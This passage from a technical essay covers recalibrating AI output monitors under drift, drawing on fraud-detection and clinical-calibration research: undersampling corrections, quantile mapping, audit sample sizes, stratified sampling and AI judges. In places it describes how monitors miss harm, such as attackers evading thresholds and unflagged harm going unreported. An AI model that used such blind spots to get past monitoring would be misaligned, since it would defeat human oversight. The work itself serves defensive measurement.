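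These measures don't show whether the scores are calibrated, and the combined scores probably aren't. The feedback classifier learned from payments where fraud is common, and each tree in both classifiers learned from equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine payments. The average of the two classifiers' outputs ranks payments well, but a team would have to recalibrate it before using it to forecast fraud or to set a threshold from costs.

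### Checking some less suspicious payments

If investigators check only the riskiest payments, they may never see a new kind of fraud that scores low. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, tested whether it helps to check some lower-scoring payments too. They used 12 million payments from 60 days, with 100 checks a day. The baseline was to check the 100 highest-scoring payments.

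Replacing five of the 100 checks with randomly chosen payments significantly lowered precision among the top 100. Replacing them with the payments with the most uncertain predictions didn't improve on the baseline either.

This is good evidence that random checks have a downside, but the experiment could hardly have shown a benefit. With a fraud rate of 0.2%, five random checks a day find one fraud every 100 days on average, so the model had almost nothing new to learn from. Random checks are best for estimating how much fraud the model misses, which precision among the top 100 doesn't measure. The experiment's 300 checks over 60 days were also too few for that estimate, because even if all 300 payments proved genuine, the fraud rate could still be as high as 1%, five times its actual value.

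Treating a random sample of unchecked payments as genuine worked better, without any extra checking. Each day, the system added 1,000 of these payments to the training data. About two of them would have been fraudulent, but the other 998 gave the model examples of ordinary payments. Precision rose by 5.84%, and the best results came from adding about 4,000 payments a day.

An AI company could train a monitor in the same way, since only about one in 5,000 unflagged outputs in the worked example is harmful. But it should not use these assumed labels to check calibration. They count every unflagged output as harmless, so a test based on them would show no missed harm even if there was some.

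### Correcting for undersampling

Fraud teams often train a model on all known frauds but only a small random share of genuine payments. This practice, called undersampling, saves computing time and stops the model from neglecting the rare class, but it makes the raw scores far too high. In Carcillo and colleagues' data, only 0.35% of cards with scores between 0.49 and 0.51 were fraudulent.

If the team keeps a share r of the genuine payments, the odds of fraud in the training data are 1/r times the odds in live traffic. By Bayes' rule, the correction multiplies the odds of each score by r. For a raw score s, the corrected probability is

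p = rs / (1 − s + rs)

If the team kept 1% of genuine payments (r = 0.01), a raw score of 0.5 becomes about 1%, and a raw score of 0.9 becomes 8.3%. Because the team chose r, the correction needs no new labels or estimate of the base rate, provided the base rate hasn't changed since the team collected the data.

The formula corrects for the sampling and nothing else. If the model's scores were wrong even for its own training mix, they will still be wrong afterwards. Many teams therefore use Platt scaling, which fits a regression to labelled data that includes the usual share of genuine cases. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, show that the standard version has a flaw. It assumes that

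log-odds of fraud = a + b × s

but the undersampling formula implies that

log-odds of fraud = ln r + log-odds of s

The second equation is a curve when plotted against s, and no choice of a and b in the first equation can match it. Standard Platt scaling therefore can't calibrate a model that was perfectly calibrated on its undersampled training data, however many labels the team has. Replacing s with its log-odds fixes this and gives the same regression for the intercept and slope that hospitals use. The standard version is correct for a model that pushes its probabilities towards 0.5 along a particular S-shaped curve. Random forests and boosted trees tend to do roughly this.

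Phelps and colleagues compared the options in simulations where they knew the true probabilities. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error), in percentage points, when the average probability was 0.22% and there were a million labelled cases. The columns describe the model's errors before the correction.

| Correction | No errors | Pushed towards 0.5 | Pushed towards 0 or 1 | Random errors |
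|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undersampling formula | 0.000 | 0.144 | 0.881 | 0.062 |
| Standard Platt scaling | 0.039 | 0.006 | 0.086 | 0.068 |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.039 | 0.058 |
| Flexible curve on log-odds | 0.006 | 0.017 | 0.037 | 0.058 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.069 |

The formula was perfect for a perfect model, but its typical error for an overconfident model was four times the average probability. Platt scaling on log-odds, which fits a straight line, was never far from the best result. Phelps and colleagues recommend the flexible curve as the safer general choice, but it needs more data. With a perfect model and 100,000 labelled cases, about 220 of them positive, the curve's typical error was 0.045 points, compared with 0.018 for the straight line. An operator with a few hundred harmful examples should probably start with the straight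 line.

Some teams add artificial frauds instead of discarding genuine payments. A popular method, SMOTE, creates each one by interpolating between two similar real frauds. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested whether the same kind of formula can correct the scores afterwards, using gradient-boosted trees on five public datasets. The formula didn't reduce the average ECE, which was 0.090 before the correction and 0.096 after it. Isotonic regression on held-out labels reduced it to 0.026.

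Liu hypothesizes that this happens because the formula assumes the sampling changed only how common the rare class is, while SMOTE also changes what its members look like. The datasets were small, and the most unbalanced had only 70 negative cases for each positive one, compared with 999 in the worked example, but the argument doesn't depend on the size of the data. A developer who trains a monitor on harmful prompts written by a language model should expect the same problem, because artificial attacks may differ from real ones. The developer would then need to recalibrate the scores on real labelled traffic.

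### Replacing a model without changing the workload

Fraudsters adapt, so teams replace their models often. Each new model distributes its scores differently, so a threshold that gave 100 alerts a day might give 300, even if the new model ranks payments better. Sift Science's *Models in Disguise* warns that engineers can miss this change because ROC curves ignore the scores' values, while customers rely on a predictable number of scores above a fixed threshold.

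A common solution is quantile mapping:

1. Run the old and new models on the same recent traffic.
2. For each new score, find the share of traffic that the new model scores higher.
3. Replace the new score with the old model's score at the same rank.

In the worked example, the old monitor flags 1.079% of outputs. After mapping, the new monitor flags the same percentage of the same traffic at the same threshold, though not necessarily the same outputs. The mapping needs no labels and keeps the new monitor's ranking, apart from any ties it creates.

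*MUSE* (2026) describes a system of this kind that Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, uses for several dozen clients. The system corrects the scores for biased sampling, then maps their quantiles. Feedzai can therefore update a model without knowing its clients' thresholds.

Scores can become miscalibrated even when the number of alerts stays stable. If the new monitor's queue is the same length but contains 900 harmful outputs instead of 800, precision rises from 7.4% to 8.3%, but the mapped scores still predict 7.4%. The operator needs new audit labels to correct the scores.

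*Population-Calibrated Graph Screening at 835-Million-Address Scale, with Label-Free Transfer to New Chains* (2026) also stresses that a stable alert rate is not the same as a stable false-positive rate. An operator might flag the top 0.1% of all outputs, hoping for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In the worked example, if scores follow bell curves, nearly half of those 1,000 flagged outputs would be harmful, so the false-positive rate would be only about 0.05%. The paper, which screens cryptocurrency addresses, also shows that tied scores can change how many items a threshold flags. One threshold should have flagged about 13,100 of 131 million addresses but flagged only 281, because so many had the same score. A monitor that rates outputs from 1 to 10 could easily have this problem.

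An operator who fits the mapping only when replacing the monitor will still see the queue grow if traffic changes later, but refitting it every week hides the change. Suppose harmless scores rise enough to double the false-positive rate to 2%. Weekly refitting would keep the queue at 10,790, but if scores follow a bell curve, the detection rate would fall from 80% to about 72%, and the operator couldn't tell from the queue's length.

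*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) instead maps every new model's scores to a scale based on false-positive rates. On this scale, 1% of harmless inputs score at least 0.3, 0.1% score at least 0.5, and 0.01% score at least 0.7. Berlin, who works on AI security at Cisco, chose these values for that field. The method uses only harmless examples, so changes in attacks don't affect the meaning of the scores. Attackers may still learn to stay below the threshold, as with any score.

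Berlin tested the method on a public set of card payments, using 59,706 genuine payments to fit the map and 139,315 others to check it. The false-positive rates were 1.023%, 0.1005% and 0.0093% for targets of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, though the last figure is based on only 13 false positives. All the payments came from the same dataset, so the test didn't include drift. Berlin notes that a change in legitimate behaviour would shift the rate at every threshold.

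Berlin's planning rule requires 64,000 harmless examples to estimate a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within a quarter of its value. An AI company could take 64,000 random outputs, audit them from the highest score down, and stop at the 64th harmless one. In the worked example with bell-curve scores, this would take about 100 audits. The lower-scoring outputs need no labels because they don't affect the threshold.

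### Nobody disputes a missed output

For both AI monitors and fraud models, harm is rare, reviewers see only the highest scores, attackers adapt, and developers keep replacing the model. Training on recent verdicts, correcting for undersampling and mapping scores between model versions should therefore work for monitors too, within the limits above.

The main difference between fraud detection and AI monitoring is that a bank eventually gets labels for many of the frauds its model missed, because most people notice money missing from their account. A user who gets help with a cyberattack has no reason to report it, and the victim may never learn that an AI system was involved. An AI company therefore can't assume that an old output is harmless because nobody has complained. It also has no natural source of data for a classifier like the one Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained on late labels.

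Suppose attackers cut the detection rate from 80% to 20%, so that 800 of 1,000 cases are missed. A bank would hear about many of the 800 missed frauds within a month or two. An AI company that treated unflagged outputs as harmless would count only the 200 harmful outputs its monitor flagged and conclude that the monitor had caught all of them.

The complaints an AI company receives may be misleading, because users whose harmless requests are blocked have a reason to object and those whose harmful requests succeed do not. A company that adjusted its threshold in response to complaints would tend to keep raising it.

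AI companies have an advantage over banks because their reviewers can often judge an output from its text, without waiting for a victim to come forward. Verification latency then depends mostly on how soon the company chooses to audit. But the company has to pay for labels that banks get from their customers. In the worked example, finding one missed harmful output by randomly auditing unflagged traffic takes about 5,000 audits, or more than 800 hours of review.

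## How many audits does each kind of recalibration need?

The number of audits needed to recalibrate a monitor depends mostly on how many harmful outputs they have to find. Correcting a single number takes about 100 harmful outputs, and at a base rate of 0.1%, reviewers have to read about 100,000 random outputs to find that many. Auditing only flagged outputs reduces the number of audits by a factor of about 80, but it corrects the scores only in the review queue. Resetting a threshold takes far fewer audits because it depends on harmless outputs, which are plentiful.

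The table shows how many audits each repair needs in the worked example. The repairs are listed from the smallest change to the largest, as in the hospital comparisons, with the threshold last.

| Repair | Target | Random audits | Audits of flagged outputs | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New intercept | Standard error of 0.1 in the log O:E ratio | 100,000 | 1,250 | Every score needs the same correction in log-odds |
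| Intercept and slope | As above, and a standard error of 0.051 in the slope | 100,000 | 3,400 | The error is a straight line in log-odds, and scores follow bell curves |
| Smooth curve | 200 harmful and 200 harmless outputs | 200,000 | 2,700 | A medical rule of thumb carries over to monitors |
| Ten histogram bins | Every bin within 1 percentage point, with 90% confidence | 265,000 | 265,000 | None about the shape of the scores |
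| Full refit of 15 coefficients | 480 harmful outputs | 480,000 | 6,500 | One transplant study is a fair guide |
| Threshold for a 1% false-positive rate | Standard error of 0.1 percentage points | 9,900 | About 107, if the threshold needs to rise | Harmless traffic stays as it was in the sample |

All of these figures assume independent outputs. Outputs from the same user tend to resemble one another, so each extra one that reviewers sample adds less information. With m outputs per user and a correlation of r between their labels, the operator needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many audits. Ten outputs per user and a correlation of 0.1 would nearly double every figure. Sampling some scores more heavily than others can reduce the number of audits needed.

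### A new intercept

Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, work out how many patients researchers need to test a risk model. If φ is the share of cases with the event and SE is the standard error of the natural logarithm of the O:E ratio, the number of cases is

N = (1 − φ) / (φ × SE²)

A standard error of 0.1 gives a 95% confidence interval from about 18% below the estimated ratio to 22% above it. In random traffic, φ is 0.001, so N is 0.999/(0.001 × 0.01), or about 100,000. In the review queue, φ is 0.074 and N is about 1,250. Both samples contain roughly 100 harmful outputs, because when φ is small, the number of harmful outputs needed is about 1/SE², whatever the value of φ. Halving the standard error takes four times as many audits.

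The random sample would occupy all 45 reviewers for more than nine weeks, and the flagged sample for less than five hours.

The formula gives the sample size for measuring the O:E ratio. Correcting the scores takes nearly the same sample, since the new intercept is close to the logarithm of the ratio. The intercept estimate is slightly less precise because outputs that are almost certainly harmful carry little information about the size of the shift. If scores follow bell curves, these samples give the fitted intercept a standard error of about 0.12 in random traffic and 0.13 in the queue.

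An operator could also accept a less precise estimate. Riley and colleagues apply the formula to a model of heart-valve failure, which affects 1.8% of patients. They accept an interval from 0.62 to 1.62, which needs 909 patients, because even the upper end is only 1.1 percentage points above the predicted rate. The same standard error would require about 17,000 random audits for a monitor. A small absolute difference is less reassuring here, because if the operator expected 1,000 harmful outputs a week, a ratio of 1.62 would mean 620 more.

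### What 1,250 flagged audits leave uncorrected

A sample of only flagged outputs needs fewer audits, but it contains none of the 200 harmful outputs a week that score below the threshold. Measuring the O:E ratio among unflagged outputs to the same precision would take about 495,000 audits, because only one in 5,000 of them is harmful.

The operator could apply the queue's correction to all scores, but this assumes that the odds of harm have changed by the same factor at every score. That assumption holds under label shift but is badly wrong when attackers learn to evade the monitor.

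An operator can therefore use 1,250 flagged audits to forecast the queue's precision or to decide whether to raise the threshold. The operator needs labels from below the threshold to decide whether to lower it or to estimate total harm.

### Adding a slope

The number of audits needed for the slope depends on how widely the scores vary. Let p be the probability of harm and L its log-odds. Riley and colleagues' formula uses three averages over the outputs: A is the mean of p(1 − p), B is the mean of L × p(1 − p), and C is the mean of L² × p(1 − p). Then

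N = A / (SE² × (AC − B²))

For the heart-valve model, this gives 9,835 patients, almost eleven times as many as for the O:E ratio. The slope needs more patients mainly because its target is stricter. Riley and colleagues want a standard error of 0.051 for the slope, which gives an interval from 0.9 to 1.1 when the true slope is 1, but accept 0.245 for the log of the O:E ratio. With a target of 0.051 for both, the ratio would need about 21,000 patients, more than twice as many as the slope.

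For the monitor in the worked example, with bell-curve scores, estimating the slope takes about 90,000 random audits, so the 100,000 audits for the intercept would be enough. The queue contains a narrower range of scores, so estimating the slope there takes about 3,400 flagged audits. If a monitor gave the same score to everything it flagged, no number of flagged audits would reveal the slope.

These figures are sensitive to the assumed distribution of scores. When Riley and colleagues replaced the skewed distribution in the heart-valve example with a bell curve fitted by eye, the required sample fell from 9,835 to 4,555. A hospital often has to guess the distribution from a published chart, but an AI company can calculate the three averages from a week of its own unlabelled scores, provided the scores are already roughly calibrated.

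### Smooth curves and the 200-event rule

Guidance for smooth calibration curves comes more from experiments than from formulas. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) used records of more than two million British patients to test six models of heart disease and diabetes risk. They drew 10,000 samples at each of several sizes, from 5 events to 1,000, and compared each sample's results with those from the full data. They recommend at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. Van Calster and colleagues suggest a minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise curve, and consider it defensible to estimate only the intercept and slope in small datasets.

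Finding 200 harmful outputs would take 200,000 random audits or 2,700 audits of flagged outputs. Even 200 harmful outputs may be too few. One of the models that Collins and colleagues tested overestimated high risks, and even samples with 1,000 events understated the error. Snell (2021) found in simulations that the precision of calibration measures depends on the spread of the predictions as well as the number of events.

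Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, recommend calculating the sample size for each model instead. For a model of deterioration in COVID-19 patients, they calculate a sample of 949 patients, 408 of whom would deteriorate. In simulated samples of that size, the calibration curves differed by 5 to 15 percentage points at most levels of risk. With 200 events, they differed by 15 to 20 points.

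A hospital may be able to tolerate such differences, but an operator with a 2% threshold can't. The rule of 200 events also doesn't cover where on the curve the events should fall. Most of the harmful outputs in a queue may have high scores, leaving few labels near the threshold, where the operator most needs an accurate curve. The rule is best seen as a minimum for drawing a curve at all.

### Histogram bins

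Histogram binning makes no assumption about the shape of the calibration curve. The operator sorts the labelled outputs by score, divides them into bins of equal size, and replaces every score with the harmful share of its bin. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, prove a limit on the error. With n labels, B bins and a probability α that the guarantee fails, every bin's estimate is within ε of its true share, where

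ε = √[ ln(2B/α) / (2(n/B − 1)) ]

and n/B is rounded down. The proof requires that the labelled outputs are independent and come from the same traffic as the outputs to be scored.

With ten bins and 90% confidence, about 2,900 labels are enough to keep the error of the standard version of the method to at most 10 percentage points. That error is too large to be useful for rare harm, since even the top bin of random traffic would be only about 1% harmful. Reducing the error to one percentage point takes 265,000 labels. Auditing only flagged outputs doesn't reduce this number, because the formula doesn't depend on the base rate. At that size, the audit would use about 25 weeks of the review queue.

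The guarantee is conservative. On a dataset of credit-card defaults, Gupta and Ramdas found that 500 labels kept the error within 10 points for 90% of cases, while their theory required 1,500 for this weaker target. But even if the one-point target also needed only a third of the labels the theory requires, most operators would be unable to collect enough.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, compare how costs grow as the operator asks for a smaller error ε or more bins B:

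- Fitting a simple function, such as Platt scaling, takes a number of labels proportional to 1/ε².
- Histogram binning takes a number proportional to B/ε².
- Their own method, scaling-binning, takes a number that grows roughly as 1/ε² + B.

Scaling-binning first fits a simple function to the labels. It then divides the scores into equal-sized bins and replaces each score with the average of the function's values in its bin. The function's values vary much less within a bin than the labels do, so their average is more precise. Only the first step uses labels, so an operator with a million unlabelled scores a week could add bins without extra audits.

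On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 labelled images and 100 bins per class, scaling-binning had a 35% lower calibration error than histogram binning. The guarantee for scaling-binning assumes that some function in the chosen family is nearly right and that the family is mathematically well behaved. If the true curve has a bend that no function in the family can match, more labels won't remove the resulting error.

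Binning a monitor's scores lets the operator measure the remaining calibration error. When scores are continuous, overestimates and underestimates within a group can cancel out, which makes the measured error too low. Kumar and colleagues measured an error of about 0.02 for an image classifier using 15 groups, but found that the true error was at least twice as high. For scores with B bins, they prove that the number of labels needed grows with √B for a bias-corrected estimate and with B for the usual estimate. With 100 bins, that is a factor of 10 instead of 100. These growth rates help an operator choose between methods, but they don't determine how many audits to run.

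### Reusing the old curve

If only the base rate has changed, the operator can keep the old calibration curve and use new labels only to update the base rate. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (Sun, Song and Hero, 2023) analyses this two-stage method. To reach a mean squared error of ε in the recalibrated probabilities, the number of new labels needed grows as 1/ε for the two-stage method and as 1/ε^1.5 for histogram binning from scratch. For a typical error of one percentage point, ε is 0.0001 and 1/ε^1.5 is 100 times 1/ε, before constant factors.

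One simulation had 1,000 old labels, half of them positive, and 100 new labels from traffic that was 10% positive. Using the old curve unchanged gave a mean squared error of 0.019. Recalibrating from scratch on the new labels raised the error to 0.051, while the two-stage method lowered it to 0.0034.

The theory assumes label shift. It also assumes that the true probability of harm never falls as the score rises, and that it doesn't rise steeply across a range of scores that contains few outputs. The last condition is hard to meet when harm is rare. In the worked example, which uses bell-curve scores, the probability rises from 50% to 100% within the top 0.04% of traffic.

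The guarantee also requires a minimum number of new labels. If q is the new share of the rarer class and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, the minimum is

n = (27/q) × ln(16/δ)

At a base rate of 0.1% and 90% confidence, this is about 137,000 random audits. Even with that many, the theorem's upper bound on the mean squared error is above 2, although the error can never exceed 1. The simulation is therefore better evidence for the method than the guarantee. In practice, the method needs about as many audits as fitting a new intercept, because the operator still has to find about 100 harmful outputs to estimate the new base rate with a relative standard error of 10%. Reusing the old curve avoids the further audits that fitting a new one would need.

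### A full refit

A refit needs enough events for every coefficient it estimates. In *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2019) say researchers should judge both the number of people and the number of events against the number of parameters they are considering.

The transplant study gives a rough idea of how many events refitting needs per coefficient. Schnellinger and colleagues' refitted model failed with about four deaths per coefficient. With about 32, it performed nearly as well as simple recalibration. At that ratio, a small monitor with 15 coefficients would need 480 harmful outputs, and a probe with 350,000 parameters would need more than 11 million. The probe's developer therefore has to limit how far the parameters can change instead of estimating each one freely.

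Auditing 6,500 flagged outputs for a refit would take the reviewers less than a week, but the sample would leave out attacks that score below the threshold.

### Resetting a threshold

As in the base-rate calculation, measuring a false-positive rate f takes f(1 − f)/SE² verified harmless outputs. For a rate of 1% and a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, that is 0.0099/0.001², or 9,900 outputs. The 95% interval would run from about 0.8% to 1.2%, or about 8,000 to 12,000 false flags a week in the worked example.

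An operator who wants a guarantee for any distribution might use Hoeffding's inequality, which Gupta and Ramdas also use for each bin. To be within ε of the true rate with probability 1 − α, it requires

n = ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

For 95% confidence and an error of at most 0.5 percentage points, n is about 74,000. This is more than seven times the first figure, even though the interval is more than twice as wide.

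Most of the extra audits are avoidable. Hoeffding's inequality requires 74,000 harmless outputs because it allows for the most variable case, a false positive rate of 50%, although the operator is aiming for 1%. An exact binomial interval gives the same kind of guarantee, because at a fixed threshold the number of false positives in a random sample of harmless outputs follows a binomial distribution, however the scores are distributed. With an observed rate of 1%, about 2,300 harmless outputs would put both ends of the interval within half a percentage point of that rate.

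Reviewers don't have to read all 9,900 outputs either. As in Berlin's planning rule for fraud models, they can start with the highest scores and stop at the 99th harmless output, after about 107 audits. Even the sample of 74,000 would take about 800 audits. The operator can do this every week, but the new threshold only controls the number of false flags. It doesn't recalibrate the scores or measure how much harm the monitor misses.

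### How many weeks of labels to use

An operator who can't run enough audits in one week can combine labels from several weeks, but the older labels come from older traffic. If the drift is steady, simple algebra gives the best tradeoff between having more labels and having recent ones.

Suppose that each week's audits give an estimate of the intercept with variance v, and that the true intercept moves by δ log-odds a week. Averaging the last w weeks reduces the variance to v/w. The average label is then w/2 weeks old, so the estimate lags behind the true value by δw/2. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the lag:

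error = v/w + δ²w²/4

Setting the derivative to zero gives −v/w² + δ²w/2 = 0, and therefore

w = ∛(2v/δ²)

Estimating the intercept with a standard error of 0.1, or a variance of 0.01, takes roughly 1,250 flagged audits a week. If the intercept drifts by 0.05 a week, the best window is two weeks, the cube root of twice the variance (0.02) divided by the squared drift (0.0025).

| Window | Variance | Squared lag | Typical error in log-odds |
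|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.0100 | 0.0006 | 0.10 |
| 2 weeks | 0.0050 | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| 4 weeks | 0.0025 | 0.0100 | 0.11 |
| 8 weeks | 0.0013 | 0.0400 | 0.20 |

A window slightly longer or shorter than the best one adds little error, but an eight-week window more than doubles the error. The best window also changes slowly with the audit budget because of the cube root. With 10,000 random audits a week, the variance would be ten times as high, at 0.1, and the best window would be a little over four weeks. If reviewers audited the whole queue, the best window would be about one week.

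The calculation assumes that the operator applies the new intercept as soon as the window ends. If labels take another week to arrive, the best window shrinks to about a week and a half, because the delay adds to the lag.

The transplant data allow a rough check. Between 2007–2009 and 2010–2015, the death rate fell from 17.8% to 13.2%, or about 0.02 log-odds a quarter. An intercept estimated from one quarter's deaths has a variance of about 0.02. With these values, the formula suggests a window of between four and five quarters. Schnellinger and colleagues tried windows of one, two, four and eight quarters. The four-quarter window gave the calibration intercept closest to zero, whether they updated the intercept alone or both the intercept and slope. The differences between them were small, and the Brier score was the same for all four windows, as expected from the formula's flat minimum.

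Steady drift describes slowly improving surgery or a growing customer base reasonably well, but it poorly describes a new jailbreak that spreads in a day. After a sudden change, earlier labels only pull the estimate towards the old value, so the operator should discard them and start a new window, even though the first estimates will be imprecise.

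## Which outputs should be audited, and can an AI judge label them?

Auditing only flagged outputs can't show how much harm a monitor misses. To measure that, an operator has to audit outputs from the whole range of scores, which takes fewer audits if reviewers sample outputs just below the threshold more heavily than the rest. An AI judge, a language model that labels outputs in place of a person, can reduce the human work further, but it has to be extremely accurate. When one output in a thousand is harmful, a judge that mislabels just one harmless output in a thousand saves less than half of the human audits.

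### What the queue can't show

In the worked example, reviewers who audit the whole queue find 800 harmful outputs. They would find the same 800 whether the monitor had missed none, 200 or 3,200 others, so its detection rate could be 100%, 80% or 20%.

Reviewers would have to read about 49,500 of the 989,210 unflagged outputs, chosen at random, to find ten of the 200 misses. That would take all 45 reviewers about four and a half weeks, and an estimate based on ten misses would still have a standard error of 32%.

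### Auditing near misses more often

Stratified sampling needs fewer audits. The operator divides the unflagged outputs into score bands, called strata, and audits a random sample from each band at a different rate. Each harmful output that reviewers find counts as one divided by its chance of selection, so if they audit one in 50 outputs in a band, each harmful output they find there counts as 50. This method, called inverse-probability weighting, gives the correct number of harmful unflagged outputs on average, as long as every band's audit rate is above zero.

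The rates do affect precision. For a fixed number of audits, the standard error is smallest when

audits in a band ∝ N × √(p(1 − p))

where N is the number of outputs in the band and p is the share that are harmful. The table applies this rule to 10,000 audits, assuming that scores follow bell curves.

| Band of unflagged outputs | Outputs | Harmful | Audits | Expected finds | Each find counts as |
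|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 40,096 | 136 | 3,000 | 10.2 | 13 |
| Middle | 199,858 | 58 | 4,300 | 1.2 | 46 |
| Lowest scores | 749,256 | 6 | 2,700 | 0.02 | 278 |

With stratified sampling, the estimate of 200 misses has a standard error of about 79, compared with 141 for 10,000 random audits. Random sampling would need about 32,000 audits to reach the same standard error. The stratified sample contains almost six times as many harmful outputs but reduces the audits needed by only a factor of 3.2, because each one found near the threshold represents fewer outputs. Varying the audit rate smoothly with the score would raise that factor to about 4, so three bands achieve most of the possible gain.

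The operator has to guess the number of harmful outputs in each band beforehand, using the monitor's scores or earlier audits. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, using a simulation based on their system at Pinterest. As they made the risk scores progressively worse at separating violating from non-violating content, the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value, while the confidence interval became 27% and then 63% wider. Weighted sampling is therefore well suited to drift, because it still works when the monitor's scores are no longer calibrated.

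Pinterest has used the system daily for over a year. The system samples each piece of content with a probability that depends on the content's view count and risk score. In three policy areas, violations were 6 to 11 times as common in these samples as in samples based on views alone.

### Finds that count for too much

Oversampling high scores too heavily can make the estimate less precise. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, sampling in proportion to the score made the confidence interval about 46% narrower than ignoring the score. Sampling in proportion to the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as sampling in proportion to the score. Nearly all the audits went to the outputs with the highest scores, so the few violations found elsewhere had very large weights.

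The lowest band in the table has a milder version of this problem. Reviewers find harm there in only about one sample in 50, but a single find adds 278 to an estimate that should be 200. The operator should have a second person check the label before acting on such a find, but shouldn't discard the find, because that would bias the estimate. For this reason, Pinterest sends the finds that most influence an estimate to policy experts.

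The lowest band should still be audited, even though it contains only six of the 200 misses. Moving its audits to the other two bands would reduce the standard error from 79 to 57, but the estimate would then stay the same if attackers found a way to get 500 harmful outputs a week into the lowest band. With 2,700 audits there, reviewers would have an 83% chance of finding at least one of them. Similarly, Carcillo and colleagues cite earlier research on training, which found that choosing the most uncertain cases helps a model adapt to drift near its decision boundary, while random sampling works better for drift far from it.

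### Choosing audits as labels arrive

An operator can also adjust the sampling rates as labels come in. Marchant and Rubinstein (2017), in *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS*, developed a method for checking software that matches records of the same product or person in two databases. True matches are about as rare as harmful outputs, at one in 1,000 to 3,400 pairs in four of their datasets. Their method, OASIS, works as follows:

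1. Divide the pairs into bands by similarity score and guess the share of true matches in each.
2. Calculate the sampling rates that would give the most precise estimate if the guesses were right.
3. Draw a pair at those rates, have a person label it, and update the guess for its band.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the label budget runs out.

OASIS needed up to 83% fewer labels than the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. Dividing the pairs into bands without oversampling any of them was hardly better than random sampling. On a dataset where the classes were equally common, all the methods performed about the same.

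Marchant and Rubinstein also prove that every band needs some audits. The theoretically best rates can be zero for some pairs, and the estimate may then never approach the true value, however many labels the operator collects. OASIS avoids this by drawing a small share of pairs purely at random. In the experiments this share was one in 1,000, so a single find could count up to 1,000 times as much as in a random sample.

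*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) introduced a more general approach, which uses a model's predictions for all outputs and focuses human audits on those where the model is most uncertain. If each prediction is a calibrated probability p that the output is harmful, the best sampling rate is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), the same rule as for bands. An output with a 1% chance of being harmful would be about ten times as likely to be audited as one with a 0.01% chance.

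The method can do worse than random sampling if the model is overconfident. An output that the model wrongly considers safe has very little chance of being selected, so it gets a very large weight if it is. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) saw this happen with survey data when they had few labels for estimating the model's errors. They address the problem by blending the model's sampling rates with uniform ones, moving closer to uniform when the error estimates are unreliable. In their experiments, which included three tasks with labels and confidence scores from GPT-4o, the blend was essentially never worse than either method alone.

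Weighted sampling can also be used to evaluate an AI system before release. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes building a deliberately unsafe version of a model to estimate how often the normal version would produce rare harmful outputs. This can't replace audits of live traffic, because it doesn't measure what users ask for, and it relies on an AI judge to recognise the harm.

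### Combining a judge with human labels

AI judges are cheap enough to label every output. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) gives a price of $0.00156 per call for a strong judge reading a short item. At that price, labelling a million outputs would cost $1,560, as much as 156 human audits at $10 each. Judging longer outputs or applying detailed policies would cost more.

The judge's labels can't simply replace human ones. Suppose a judge detects 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In the worked example, it would flag 900 harmful outputs and 999 harmless ones, giving an estimated base rate of 0.19% when the true rate is 0.1%. Dobi and colleagues make the same calculation, so they write their judge's instructions to minimise false positives while still catching enough violations.

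One solution is to correct for the judge's known error rates, using the same formula as for a monitor's flag rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in those rates, and a rule for dividing the human labels between harmful and harmless examples. For the judge above, the paper's variance formula implies labeling about 105 harmless examples for every harmful one, so a test set with equal numbers of each would waste almost half its labels.

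Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, corrects the judge's average directly:

estimate = judge's average on all outputs + average of (human label − judge's label) on audited outputs

In the example, the judge's average is 0.19%. In a random sample, the human average would typically be 0.09 percentage points lower than the judge's, so the estimate is 0.1%. A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight that is lower when the judge is less reliable. With the best weight, the number of human labels needed falls by a share equal to the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones.

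The table shows how many human labels each method needs to estimate the base rate with a relative standard error of 20%, if the judge detects 90% of harmful outputs. Without a judge, the operator needs human labels for about 25,000 randomly chosen outputs.

| Judge's false-positive rate | Judge's precision | Correction for known error rates | PPI | PPI++ with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
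| 1% | 8% | 310,000 | 250,000 | 23,000 |
| 0.1% | 47% | 31,000 | 27,000 | 14,000 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 3,100 | 5,000 | 4,700 |

The column for known error rates counts only verified harmless outputs and treats the detection rate as known. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the known-error-rate method and plain PPI both need more human labels than using no judge.

The choice also depends on where the human labels come from. PPI assumes they are a random sample of the same traffic the judge labelled. Lee and colleagues show that PPI can be biased if the labels come from different traffic, while the correction for known error rates still works if those rates haven't changed. PPI is therefore safer for fresh random audits, and the correction is better suited to reusing old labels.

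### When a judge saves little

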